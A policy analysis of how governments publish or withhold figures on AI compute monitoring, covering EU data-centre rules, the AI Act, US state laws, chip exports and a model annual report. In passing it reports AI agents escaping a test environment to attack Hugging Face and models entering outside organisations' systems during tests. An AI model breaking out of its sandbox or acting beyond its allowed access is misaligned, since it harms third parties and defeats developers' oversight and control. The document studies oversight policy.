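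Many courts had allowed an agency to withhold such figures only if releasing them would probably cause substantial competitive harm. In June 2019 the Supreme Court rejected that test by six votes to three. According to the Department of Justice's summary, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The shops met both conditions, and the Court left open whether the second is required.

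Justice Stephen Breyer, writing also for Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor, agreed that the old test was too demanding but would still have required genuine harm to the owner's business. He argued that the Act is a tool for examining the relationship between government and business, so it should not be unavailable "whenever government and business wish it so". His objection applies strongly to compute monitoring, because a cloud provider and an agency could both prefer to keep a report secret, the provider to avoid criticism and the agency to avoid questions about why it did nothing.

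Companies publish some facts about their data centres and would find it hard to claim that those are confidential. But they seldom disclose how much compute a particular customer used, so reports of individual training runs would probably meet the Court's first condition. An agency has more control over the second condition. If it tells companies from the start that it will publish certain totals, they can't later say it promised to keep those totals private. A 2016 amendment to the Act, which came too late to apply to the newspaper's request, also requires agencies to foresee some harm before they withhold a record. Judges have disagreed about how much harm agencies must foresee to withhold business information.

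Exemption 4 allows an agency to withhold information but doesn't require it to. The Trade Secrets Act often does, because it makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose companies' confidential figures unless the law authorises the disclosure. A statute that required the publication of specified totals would remove the risk of prosecution for the officials who compile them.

Export-control law is stricter. Under section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Department of Commerce must withhold information it obtains through licence applications, reporting duties and enforcement, unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that release is in the national interest. The clause contains no competitive-harm test, and a company doesn't have to show that it kept the information private. Congress has more access than the public. The chair or senior minority member of a relevant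 committee can request the information, but the committee may not pass on confidential material unless it decides that withholding the material would be against the national interest.

The secrecy of a compute report would therefore depend partly on which law created the reporting duty. The department based its 2024 proposal for cloud providers on emergency economic powers, so the export-control clause would not automatically have covered those reports. If Congress added a similar duty to the export-control statute, the clause would cover individual filings from the start. The department publishes yearly totals of export licence decisions, which suggests it doesn't think the clause bars publishing totals.

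### Energy reports from European data centres

The European Union already collects figures from data centres and publishes only totals. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) covers data centres whose computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. By 15 May each year, operators must report separately on each site for the previous calendar year. Each report includes the site's name, owner, operator, municipality, opening date, floor area and power demand, and its energy use, both in total and for computing equipment. It also covers water, waste heat and renewable energy.

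The Commission can see all the reports, and each national government can see those from its own territory. The public gets totals and averages for each country and for the EU, as Inside Energy & Environment's *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU* (2024) explains. EUDCA, a trade association for data-centre operators, counts nine published items, including the number of reporting sites, their total power demand and their average efficiency.

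Country totals can still break the disclosure-control rules. Suppose ten data centres report in a small country, eight owned by one company and two by another. The total appears to have ten contributors, but each company can subtract its own sites' energy use from it and learn the other's. sdcTools recommends combining all of a company's sites before applying any rule. Officials can do this because the EU scheme collects the owners' names.

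The dispute over the EU's data centre database is about whether it keeps too much secret. The European Commission (2023) planned from its first draft to publish the data in aggregated form. In early 2024, Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, proposed adding the same clause, which would make all information about individual data centres confidential. DigitalEurope (2024) argued that some of the required information was commercially sensitive and needed more protection from disclosure. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, found that the clause appeared almost word for word in the final regulation. Under the regulation, officials must also treat the information as commercially confidential when someone requests it under EU transparency laws.

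Ten legal scholars told the two journalists that the clause could breach EU transparency rules, in particular the EU's obligations under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. One of them, Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam, said officials should decide case by case what deserves protection. In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to remove the clause (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*). The Commission said confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. That is true of the plan to publish only totals, but it doesn't explain why the Commission later added a ban on releasing individual reports.

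The companies have a point about large AI sites, because a competitor could estimate a site's computing capacity from its energy use. A site that uses 876 gigawatt-hours a year draws 100 megawatts on average. Epoch estimates that an AI data centre draws about twice as much power as its chips alone, so the chips would draw about 50 megawatts. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so this is equivalent to about 71,000 H100s running at full power. The estimate would be rough, but a series of annual figures would show how fast the company was expanding.

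This argument doesn't justify the whole clause, which covers a site's name and municipality as well as its energy use, and applies to ordinary corporate servers unrelated to AI. The directive behind the scheme exempted information protected by trade-secret and confidentiality law, but the regulation treats every item in every report as commercially confidential. The directive also requires governments to make operators publish information about their own sites. EUDCA considers the two approaches hard to reconcile and says each country must choose between them, so the same figure could be public in one country and secret in another.

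Schmidt and Joyner write, citing people close to the matter, that the Commission fears operators would stop reporting if it published individual figures. Yet even with those figures kept secret, only about 770 data centres, or 36 per cent of those covered, had reported, and the Commission considered only 80 per cent of the data reliable. Publication might have made the response even worse, but there is no comparison that would settle this. The clause also keeps the names of the 770 secret, so local residents and journalists can't find out which of the other 1,400 or so have ignored the law.

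The Commission has since proposed publishing a little more. According to the law firm Philip Lee, a draft from March 2026 would give each reporting data centre a public label from August 2027, with classes for its energy and water efficiency. Everything not on the label would stay confidential. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* reports that a revised draft followed in July.

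Efficiency is safer to publish than energy use because it is a ratio. The energy measure divides a site's total energy use by the energy its computing equipment uses. A site that uses 120 gigawatt-hours in total and 100 for computing scores 1.2, and so does one that uses 12 in total and 10 for computing. A competitor can learn from the score how well a company runs its cooling but not how many chips it has, unless the competitor already knows one of the two amounts. The water measure is also a ratio, so people who live near a data centre will be able to see whether it uses water efficiently, but not how much it takes from the local supply.

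## What governments already publish about AI computing

The European data-centre figures cover energy and water, and don't show who is training large models. Other laws come closer to compute reporting. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify officials of very large training runs, several American states use incident reports and audits, and the US Department of Commerce licenses exports of advanced chips. Officials receive a lot of information under these laws but have so far published little of it.

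### What developers must file in Europe

The AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its developer used more than 10^23 operations to train it. The developer must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

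The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of harm that could affect the whole EU market. Its developer must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and hacking. The Commission is reviewing the threshold. In the earlier example of a foreign customer, the 25,000 chips would reach the current threshold about 12 days into their 120-day job.

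A developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. The period starts when the model passes the threshold or when it becomes known that it will, so a developer planning a very large run may have to notify well before the run ends. The developer can argue that its model is harmless despite its size. If the developer doesn't notify, the Commission can still designate the model.

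The notification has to contain enough information to show that the model meets the condition. The technical documentation is more detailed, and an annex to the Act requires it to include the number of operations used in training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. Companies keep this file and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office can therefore find out how much compute went into any model the Act covers.

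The public gets only the summary of training data, which each developer publishes itself and which does not cover compute. Compliance has been poor among the largest companies. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found five summaries to assess, mostly from open-source developers, and gave four a passing grade. As of March, OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none.

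### The missing list of models

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. The notification duty has applied since August 2025, but no list appears to be public as of early December 2026. The article sets no deadline for publishing the first version.

The duty is subject to the protection of trade secrets. That is a good reason to leave out a model that a company is still training, since competitors would otherwise hear of it months before its release, but a poor reason to leave out one that anyone can buy. Yet in September the Commission wouldn't say which model versions were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, which cites the German technology site heise.

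The Commission does publish names in other cases. When enforcement began in August, it released a list of more than 180 organisations that had signed a voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). That list was easier to publish than a list of high-risk models, because companies usually want people to know they have signed a code. Being listed as the maker of a high-risk model is less flattering, and some companies may dispute it.

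Even a complete list would be only a rough guide to compute. It would show which models had exceeded the threshold, but not whether a developer had used 2 × 10^25 operations or fifty times as many. It would also mix models that companies had notified with any that the Commission had designated for reasons other than compute.

### What the confidentiality article covers

Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone who applies the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. The interests it protects include trade secrets and source code, the effectiveness of inspections and investigations, and public and national security. The secrecy clause for data centres is much broader.

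An official who published the compute figure in a developer's documentation could easily breach Article 78. But publishing the yearly number of notifications would reveal no trade secret unless so few companies notified that a competitor could identify them, and even then it would reveal only that a company had trained a model of a certain size. The public has no such number mainly because the Act does not require the Commission to compile one.

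Confidentiality may also limit what companies learn about cases against them. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which a company could see the Commission's file only through outside advisers.

### How many requests has the Commission sent?

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and other information, evaluate a model, order changes and impose fines. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which can't be right because the press had reported the requests by 26 August.

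In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had sent safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave to outside evaluators, and how they monitored a model's use after release. She did not name the companies. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. These companies had not published the summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

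On 1 September the Commission told reporters that it had sent requests to more than 30 companies, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). In this account the figure covers safety and copyright together. This account and the version in which more than 30 companies received copyright questions could both be true, but it is unclear how many companies received safety questions. The Commission also didn't say which countries the companies were based in.

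The public has one round number, which officials gave to journalists, and two accounts of what it includes. The Act doesn't require the Commission to publish a total, and the Commission doesn't seem to have published one voluntarily.

A useful total would also have to count different kinds of request separately. The August letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, a company that ignores the first request can receive a second, and it risks a fine only if it ignores that one too. If the Commission counted first and later requests together, a rise could mean that it was questioning more companies or that the same companies were refusing to reply.

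### Incidents that officials read about in the press

The Commission sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered the computer systems of three organisations during tests.

ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on 6 November. Virkkunen said the companies had been reporting incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission was therefore asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

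The Commission already had a standard form, which MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* describes as a way to make reporting more consistent. The form couldn't solve the problem Virkkunen described, that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If the Commission had published the number of incident reports it had received by November, the figure would have been accurate but would have left out incidents that Virkkunen's staff had read about in newspapers. The FBI's count of searches had the same weakness.

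Enforcement is hard to follow from outside. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* describes the Commission's autumn requests as an investigation, but in November Virkkunen spoke of opening investigations as a step the Commission could still take. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* noted in October that the legal form of the requests was not public and that the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the AI Office briefed its Advisory Forum on enforcement on 16 November. The forum's two new chairs come from a civil-society group and an AI company, so some outsiders are getting regular briefings.

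### How the Commission interprets the Act

The Commission is more open about how it interprets the law. It has published guidelines on which models and companies the rules cover, and its *General FAQ* presents them as the Commission's own reading of the Act's main concepts. The definition of a general-purpose model by its training compute comes from these guidelines. A developer can read them before starting a training run and work out whether it has to comply.

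The July incidents raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during a test. Some lawyers think it doesn't, because the Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

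This interpretation makes sense as policy, because an attack on Hugging Face does the same damage whether or not the model is on sale. Its legal basis is weaker, and companies may challenge it in court. The interpretation also affects the statistics, because it determines whether developers have to report such incidents. So far, the public knows of it from an official's remarks to journalists, not from a document that sets out the reasoning, as a FISA Court opinion does.

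### Incident reports and audits in American states

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained or started training a model using more than 10^26 operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

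All the developers it covers must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 2027 the office must write an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about these incidents. The report must leave out anything that would expose trade secrets or endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The incident reports themselves are exempt from California's public-records law. The state's Attorney General will produce a similar annual report on what whistleblowers at the companies have disclosed.

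The numbers in these reports may be very small, because the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts if it undermines the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but not if it occurs in a test designed to provoke such behavior. The attack on Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone, and it began during a test of hacking skills, so lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI had to report it under SB 53. California could therefore report zero incidents for 2026, even though the attack was one of the year's most widely reported AI incidents.

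The state uses compute only to decide who must comply. Developers don't have to report how much compute they used, and the annual summaries won't include the number of companies or models above 10^26 operations.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also focuses on incidents. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will issue annual reports. The Attorney General can sue a developer that fails to report or makes false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 focuses on audits of safety practices by outsiders, who can check whether a developer follows its own rules without counting its chips.

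The federal government may try to block such laws. Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap* describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 that directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Secretary to publish an evaluation of state laws that conflict with federal policy. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so California's first summaries remain due unless a court or Congress intervenes.

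### The federal duty that President Trump revoked

For about fifteen months, the United States required companies to report on their AI computing to the Department of Commerce. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed this duty under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation. Developers that trained or planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations had to describe their training activities, how they protected the finished model against theft, and the results of its safety tests. Companies with computing clusters above a threshold of 10^20 operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 of the chips in the earlier example, had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

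In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department was already collecting reports from AI developers. In September the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. It estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds at the time, which is the closest the public got to an official figure. The department does not appear to have published how many reports it received.

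The Defense Production Act would have kept the reports secret. Under the act, the government cannot publish information that a company asks it to treat as confidential unless the President decides that withholding it would harm national defence. A count of companies would hardly have needed that protection, but neither the order nor the proposed rule required the department to publish one.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The department had not finished the rule on developer reports by then, and it appears not to have issued a final version since.

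The proposal on foreign cloud customers had two parts. The requirement to report large training runs came from Biden's 2023 order, which has been revoked. The requirement to identify foreign customers came from an order Trump signed in January 2021, which the revocation did not affect. That part could still become a rule, but it also appears to remain a proposal. If the department finished only that part, cloud providers would have to identify their foreign customers but not report what those customers trained.

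### Chip exports

Export control is the oldest of these systems and has the most published figures. A company needs a licence from the Department of Commerce to sell advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. The department sees the product, the buyer, the value and the intended use. It publishes yearly totals of the applications it approved, denied or returned without action. A company still can't ship the goods if the department returns its application, even though a return is not formally a denial.

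These totals are a poor measure of compute, because a licence for ten chips and a licence for 50,000 each count as one. Dollar values help, but they cover what companies are allowed to ship, and companies may ship less or nothing. The totals also leave out smuggled chips and exports that don't need a licence.

The export-control statute keeps individual applications confidential, so for a long time members of Congress had to ask for details. The Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act, which became law in August 2025, requires a yearly report to the responsible committees. The report must give the applicant, product, buyer, estimated value and decision for each application. It must also give the date, place and result of each end-use check, in which officials verify that exported goods are where they should be. The first report was due in August 2026.

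The law keeps the entries for individual applications secret but exempts the aggregate statistics in the same document. Congress had made the same distinction for surveillance.

The law covers only buyers that are both on certain American restricted lists and in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. A sale of 100,000 chips to a data centre in the United Arab Emirates would not be in the report.

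The department is most open about penalties. It publishes the charges and the settlement, including the company's name and the amount. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed to pay more than 140 million dollars in combined criminal and civil penalties for selling its products to a Chinese military university on the restricted list. The published documents describe what the company did and how it concealed the buyer's identity. But the sales took place between 2015 and 2021, so the case is better evidence of how enforcement worked several years ago than of how it works now.

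Export rules and much of the official guidance on them are public, but the US Commerce Department can also send a letter telling a single company that it needs a licence for a product the published rules would let it sell freely. In April 2025 the government did this to Nvidia for the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The public found out because Nvidia expected to lose up to 5.5 billion dollars and had to tell its investors. A smaller or unlisted company might not have disclosed the requirement.

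### Which figures are missing, and why

The table shows what the public can get from each regime as of early December 2026. "No duty" means no law requires officials to compile the figure. "Withheld" means officials have the information but the law restricts its release.

| Regime | Reports received | Records requested | Enforcement | Legal interpretations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Empty. Individual filings withheld; no duty to count them; the required list of models appears not to exist yet | Empty: no duty. Officials told the press "more than 30" companies | Empty: no duty to publish a yearly count. No penalty reported as of October | Guidelines published |
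| California, SB 53 | Incident summaries due from 2027. Individual reports withheld | Empty: no duty | Lawsuits would be public; no duty to count them | Empty: no duty |
| New York, RAISE Act | Annual reports to come | Empty: no duty | Lawsuits would be public; no duty to count them | Empty: no duty |
| US compute reporting, 2023 to 2025 | Empty. Individual reports withheld; no duty to count them | Empty: no duty | Empty: no duty | Thresholds and proposed rule published |
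| US chip exports | Yearly totals of licence applications. Individual applications withheld | Empty: no duty | Charges and penalties published with names | Rules and guidance published; letters to single companies withheld |

Almost all the missing totals are missing because legislators never asked for them. Secrecy laws play a smaller part, since they protect what a particular company filed, where the risk to business secrets is greatest. Companies that oppose publication can cite Article 78 or the export-control statute, but neither is the reason there is no yearly count of notifications or record requests.

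The column for record requests is empty in every row. For surveillance law, the same column is one of the fullest, because Congress ordered ODNI to count national security letters and the requests in them. The difference probably arose because the Snowden disclosures created public demand for surveillance figures, whereas few people outside the industry know that a regulator can ask an AI developer for its records.

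The EU's list of models is the only clear case in which a law requires publication but apparently nothing has been published. The case resembles that of the FISA Court ruling of March 2026, except that members of the European Parliament who ask for the list have no deadline to cite.

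## What a public report on compute monitoring could contain

Legislators who wanted yearly figures on compute monitoring would have to decide which totals to require, and how exact and recent each should be. The annual report of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) shows how much an agency can publish about filings it must keep secret. CFIUS reviews foreign purchases of American companies for risks to national security. With a few exceptions, the law forbids it to reveal even that two companies have submitted a deal. But the same statute requires the public version of its annual report to include figures such as the number of filings and the median and average time the committee took to respond to some of them.

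The figures for 2025 show part of the committee's work stage by stage. It identified thousands of deals that might have needed review but that nobody had submitted. It examined 90 of them, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested a filing for nine. Congress receives the report first and the public then gets an anonymised version, according to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026). By law the committee must also consider whether any country has a coordinated strategy to buy American companies that make critical technologies, but it left out the answer, stating that it can't summarise it meaningfully without disclosing classified information.

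### What researchers have proposed

Several proposals for compute oversight concern what companies would tell governments. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) collects recommendations that chip makers report transfers of AI chips and that cloud providers report how much compute developers use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a scheme that would require cloud providers to check their customers' identities, keep records and report suspicious activity. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests auditing the computing capacity that cloud providers supply to customers.

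Researchers writing about publication have focused mainly on reports by companies and outside evaluators. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends that developers publish a general report on the models they use internally and give a more detailed, confidential one to regulators or trusted evaluators. *AI Sandbox* (2026), which proposes a supervised environment for AI projects, suggests publishing anonymised aggregate figures, such as the number of projects in each risk class and the share that pass compliance audits.

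*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal. Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's, and publish detailed reports at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information but not a finding that merely made it look bad. The evaluators would say whether the removed passages were material to their conclusions.

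None of these proposals is a plan for a government agency to report each year on its own monitoring. The model report below borrows from them its rule on redactions and its division into a public and a confidential version. Most of its totals follow CFIUS and ODNI practice. Its delays, rounding and size classes are inferences from surveillance reporting and disclosure control, and these researchers have not recommended them.

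### The model report

Suppose developers must report large training runs every quarter, as the Department of Commerce proposed in the Federal Register (2024), and officials can secretly demand customer records from cloud providers. Under the proposal, each filing would have covered the past quarter and the developer's plans for the next six months, so the filing for October to December would have included plans up to the end of June. If the agency published its totals in April, as ODNI does, it could alert competitors to a training run that hadn't started. The model report therefore comes out on 1 July, after the period covered by those plans has ended.

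| Figure | Unit | Level of detail | Delay | Form | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filers | Developers | National total | 6 months | Exact, or "fewer than three" | The industry can already name most of them |
| Filings | Reports | National total, with "no change" reports separate | 6 months | Exact | Reveals no single company's plans |
| Late filings | Reports | National total | 6 months | Exact | Shows how well developers comply |
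| Reported compute | Operations | National total | 6 months | Withheld if it fails the disclosure test | One or two developers may account for most of it |
| Record requests | Demands | National total, in two size classes | 6 months | Exact | Figures for each provider would show evaders where to go |
| Customers covered | Accounts, each counted once | National total | 6 months | Rounded to the nearest 100 | Shows the reach of the requests but not whose records officials obtained |
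| Refusals | Demands that a provider refused at least in part | National total | 6 months | Exact | Naming the provider could attract evaders |
| Legal challenges | Court cases | National total, with results | 6 months | Exact | Shows whether a judge has examined the demands |
| Notices later given | Accounts | National total | 6 months | Exact | The customers concerned already know |
| Inquiries opened and closed | Cases | National total, by outcome | 6 months | Exact | Doesn't show whom officials are still investigating |
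| Penalties | Dollars | Each company | None | Exact, with the name | Warns other companies |
| Time taken | Days per closed inquiry | Median and average | 6 months | Exact | Shows delays without revealing how officials choose cases |
| Errors by the agency | Errors, and accounts affected | By type | 6 months | Exact | Embarrassment is no reason for secrecy |

A figure can be safe to publish in one form and risky in another. A report could give the number of late filings, which would be of little use to an evader, but not the longest delay that went unpunished, because a developer could use it to work out how long it could wait. Similarly, the report could give the number of very large record requests without disclosing the rule that officials used to choose the customers covered.

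### An invented year

All the figures in this example are invented. Nine developers file 31 reports, and 12 record requests cover 4,100 customer accounts.

| Figure | What the agency knows | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Filers | 9 developers | 9 |
| Filings | 31, including 4 that report no change | 31, including 4 that report no change |
| Late filings | 5, the latest by 70 days | 5 |
| Reported compute | 10^28 operations, in 10 training runs | 10 runs; compute withheld |
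| Record requests | 11 covering 100 accounts altogether, and 1 covering 4,000 | 11 for fewer than 100 accounts each, and 1 for 100 or more |
| Customers covered | 4,100 accounts | 4,100 |
| Refusals | 2, both by the same provider | 2 |
| Legal challenges | 1, which the provider lost | 1, decided for the agency |
| Notices later given | 38 accounts | 38 |
| Inquiries | 3 open at the start of the year, 14 opened, 9 closed | The same, and 8 still open |
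| Outcomes of closed inquiries | 6 found no violation, 2 ended in corrections, 1 in a penalty | The same |
| Penalties | 2 million dollars for a false filing | The amount, the charge and the company's name |
| Time taken | 30 to 420 days | Median 140 days, average 155 |
| Errors by the agency | 4, affecting 212 accounts | 4, affecting 212 accounts, with a description of each type |

The 31 filings don't mean that developers carried out 31 training runs. Seven developers filed in all four quarters, which makes 28 reports. Two others started planning large runs during the year, so one filed twice and the other once. One of the seven had stopped training large models, and its four filings only confirmed that nothing had changed. The Commerce Department's proposal would have required a developer in that position to keep filing until it had sent seven such quarterly reports.

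A single run can also appear in several filings. A training run that lasts from August to November, for example, appears as a plan in the first- and second-quarter filings and as an activity in the third- and fourth-quarter filings. The six developers that trained large models during the year carried out only ten runs.

### Why 12 requests could mean almost anything

Eleven of the 12 requests covered from 1 to 40 accounts each. The twelfth asked a cloud provider for the records of every customer who had rented more than a certain number of chips, and it covered 4,000 of the 4,100 accounts. A reader who saw only the number of requests might think that officials had looked into about a dozen customers.

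Averages wouldn't solve the problem, because neither the average of 342 accounts per request nor the median of 5 describes both the small requests and the large one. The two size classes, however, let a reader estimate the size of the large request. Eleven requests for fewer than 100 accounts each can't cover more than 1,089 accounts in total, so the remaining request must have covered about 3,000 or more. Legislators could then ask whether they had meant to allow demands on that scale. The count of 178 applications for business records gave them no reason to ask this about NSA's bulk collection of phone records.

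The agency would also have to explain what it counts as an account. A company may have one account for each of its research teams, so the 4,100 accounts could belong to far fewer customers. The total also leaves out searches of records the agency already holds. The agency would need to count those separately, because officials can look up any customer whose records they hold without sending another request.

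Only 38 of the 4,000 account holders, fewer than one in a hundred, have learned that officials obtained their records. All 38 were customers in small inquiries that officials have since closed. The figure shows that secrecy has so far been close to permanent for the 4,000, but it doesn't help anyone else find out whether officials have their records.

### Why the compute total fails

The six developers that trained models used 10^28 operations altogether. The largest accounted for 64 per cent, the second-largest for 28 per cent and the other four for 2 per cent each. If the agency published the total, the second-largest developer could subtract its own use and conclude that the largest had used at most 72 per cent, which is only 12.5 per cent above the true figure. With a *p* of 20, the p-per-cent rule allows the agency to publish the total only if the four smaller developers account for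 at least 12.8 per cent of it (20 per cent of 64). They account for 8 per cent, so the agency has to withhold the total.

Competitors would learn something new from the figure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on how much they disclose, found that companies still disclose little about training compute, especially for the models that use the most.

One substitute is a very wide band, such as 3 × 10^27 to 3 × 10^28 operations. The second developer could then conclude only that its rival had used less than 272 units on the same scale, which is more than four times the true figure of 64. But if total compute tripled every year, it could rise from the bottom of the band to the top over about two years without any change in the published band.

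The number of runs is more useful, but the agency can't safely break it down by size. In the invented year, the two largest developers carried out three runs each and the others one each. If the agency reported separately that there were six very large runs, each of the two could subtract its own three to learn its rival's total.

The agency could also publish the results of its checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes secure computing clusters that could take in a lot of information about a developer's work and release very little, such as a finding on whether it had complied. An annual report could likewise give findings without the information behind them. The agency might say that inspectors checked seven of the ten runs and found that the reported compute was accurate for six and too low for one. The public would learn more about compliance from these findings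 than from the compute total, because the total would include the false figure.

Inspectors could check a developer's figure against its cloud provider's records. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), providers already record how many chip-hours a customer uses and how much power the chips draw. Power use alone isn't enough to identify a training run, because a climate simulation can look similar. A count of filings can't replace these checks. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes the general point that self-reporting doesn't replace external oversight.

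If owners of large clusters had to report their computing capacity, the agency could probably also publish the total, since capacity is less concentrated than training compute. The total would show how fast the industry was expanding but not how much of the capacity developers used for training.

### Enforcement figures

The reported length of an inquiry depends on which days the agency counts. CFIUS reports that in 2025 it cleared 67 per cent of deals within the first review period. This figure excludes more than 120 days in total when CFIUS paused the review period because Congress had not provided funding. Excluding those days is reasonable for judging how efficiently officials worked, but companies still had to wait through them. A compute agency should publish the time taken both with and without such pauses.

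Figures for closed inquiries can also make an agency look faster than it is, because the median time to close falls if officials close the easy cases and leave the hard ones open. The number of inquiries still open at the end of the year, eight in the example, is a partial check on this. The number open for more than a year would be a better check.

The number of inspections is a poor measure of their quality. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. The indictment alleges that smugglers who had already shipped servers to China replaced them with non-working replicas, with serial-number stickers, to fool inspectors. If the allegation is true, each inspection of the replicas would have counted as completed. The agency should therefore also report how many of its earlier conclusions it has had to correct.

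The report needs to count both the agency's own errors and the accounts or customers they affected, for the same reason that record requests need two counts. In the invented year, three of the four errors were requests that named the wrong account, and together they affected 12 accounts. In the fourth, officials obtained the records of 200 customers who had rented too few chips for the request to cover them. Anyone who saw only the number of errors would assume that all four were minor.

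### Published definitions and a deadline

Even exact figures are hard to interpret if readers don't know how officials define the terms. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model on a large body of data (pre-training) and another 3 × 10^25 to refine its behaviour (post-training). The developer has to report if "training run" covers both stages, because the total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above the threshold of 10^26, but not if it covers only pre-training.

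Developers also use compute to run experiments, tests and their own coding assistants. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), companies probably already track their compute meticulously, and the main difficulty is sorting it into such categories. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends that developers give regulators an itemised account, with the calculation for each activity and the reasons for any estimate or exemption. The agency could then publish the kinds of exemption it accepts, without naming companies.

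"Customer" is just as ambiguous. A reseller might rent 30,000 chips from a cloud provider and divide them among 50 developers. A request for the reseller's records could count as covering one customer or 51, depending on the definition. The definition also determines whether a developer can avoid reporting by renting through four subsidiaries, each staying below the threshold.

The Commerce Department's proposal shows how specific a definition can be. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the chips in a reportable cluster had to be connected at 300 gigabits a second or faster, and the cluster had to be capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. Two halls capable of 6 × 10^19 operations a second each would therefore have to be reported only if a fast enough connection joined them into one cluster.

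Companies need such definitions to understand and obey their duties, although publishing them also helps a company that wants to stay just outside them. The agency can keep secret how it chooses which filings to check, because companies don't need to know that to comply.

A new definition can also change the totals. If the agency decided to count post-training, the number of filers might rise from seven to nine even if no developer trained more. The agency should report the total under both definitions in the year of the change.

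The dispute over the FISA Court's March 2026 ruling shows that a deadline needs a clear starting date and an automatic consequence. The agency could have 60 days to publish a definition after first applying it to a company. If it missed the deadline, it could not penalise anyone under that definition until it was published. The US Freedom of Information Act already has a similar rule that bars an agency from relying on an unpublished interpretation against someone who had no actual notice of it.

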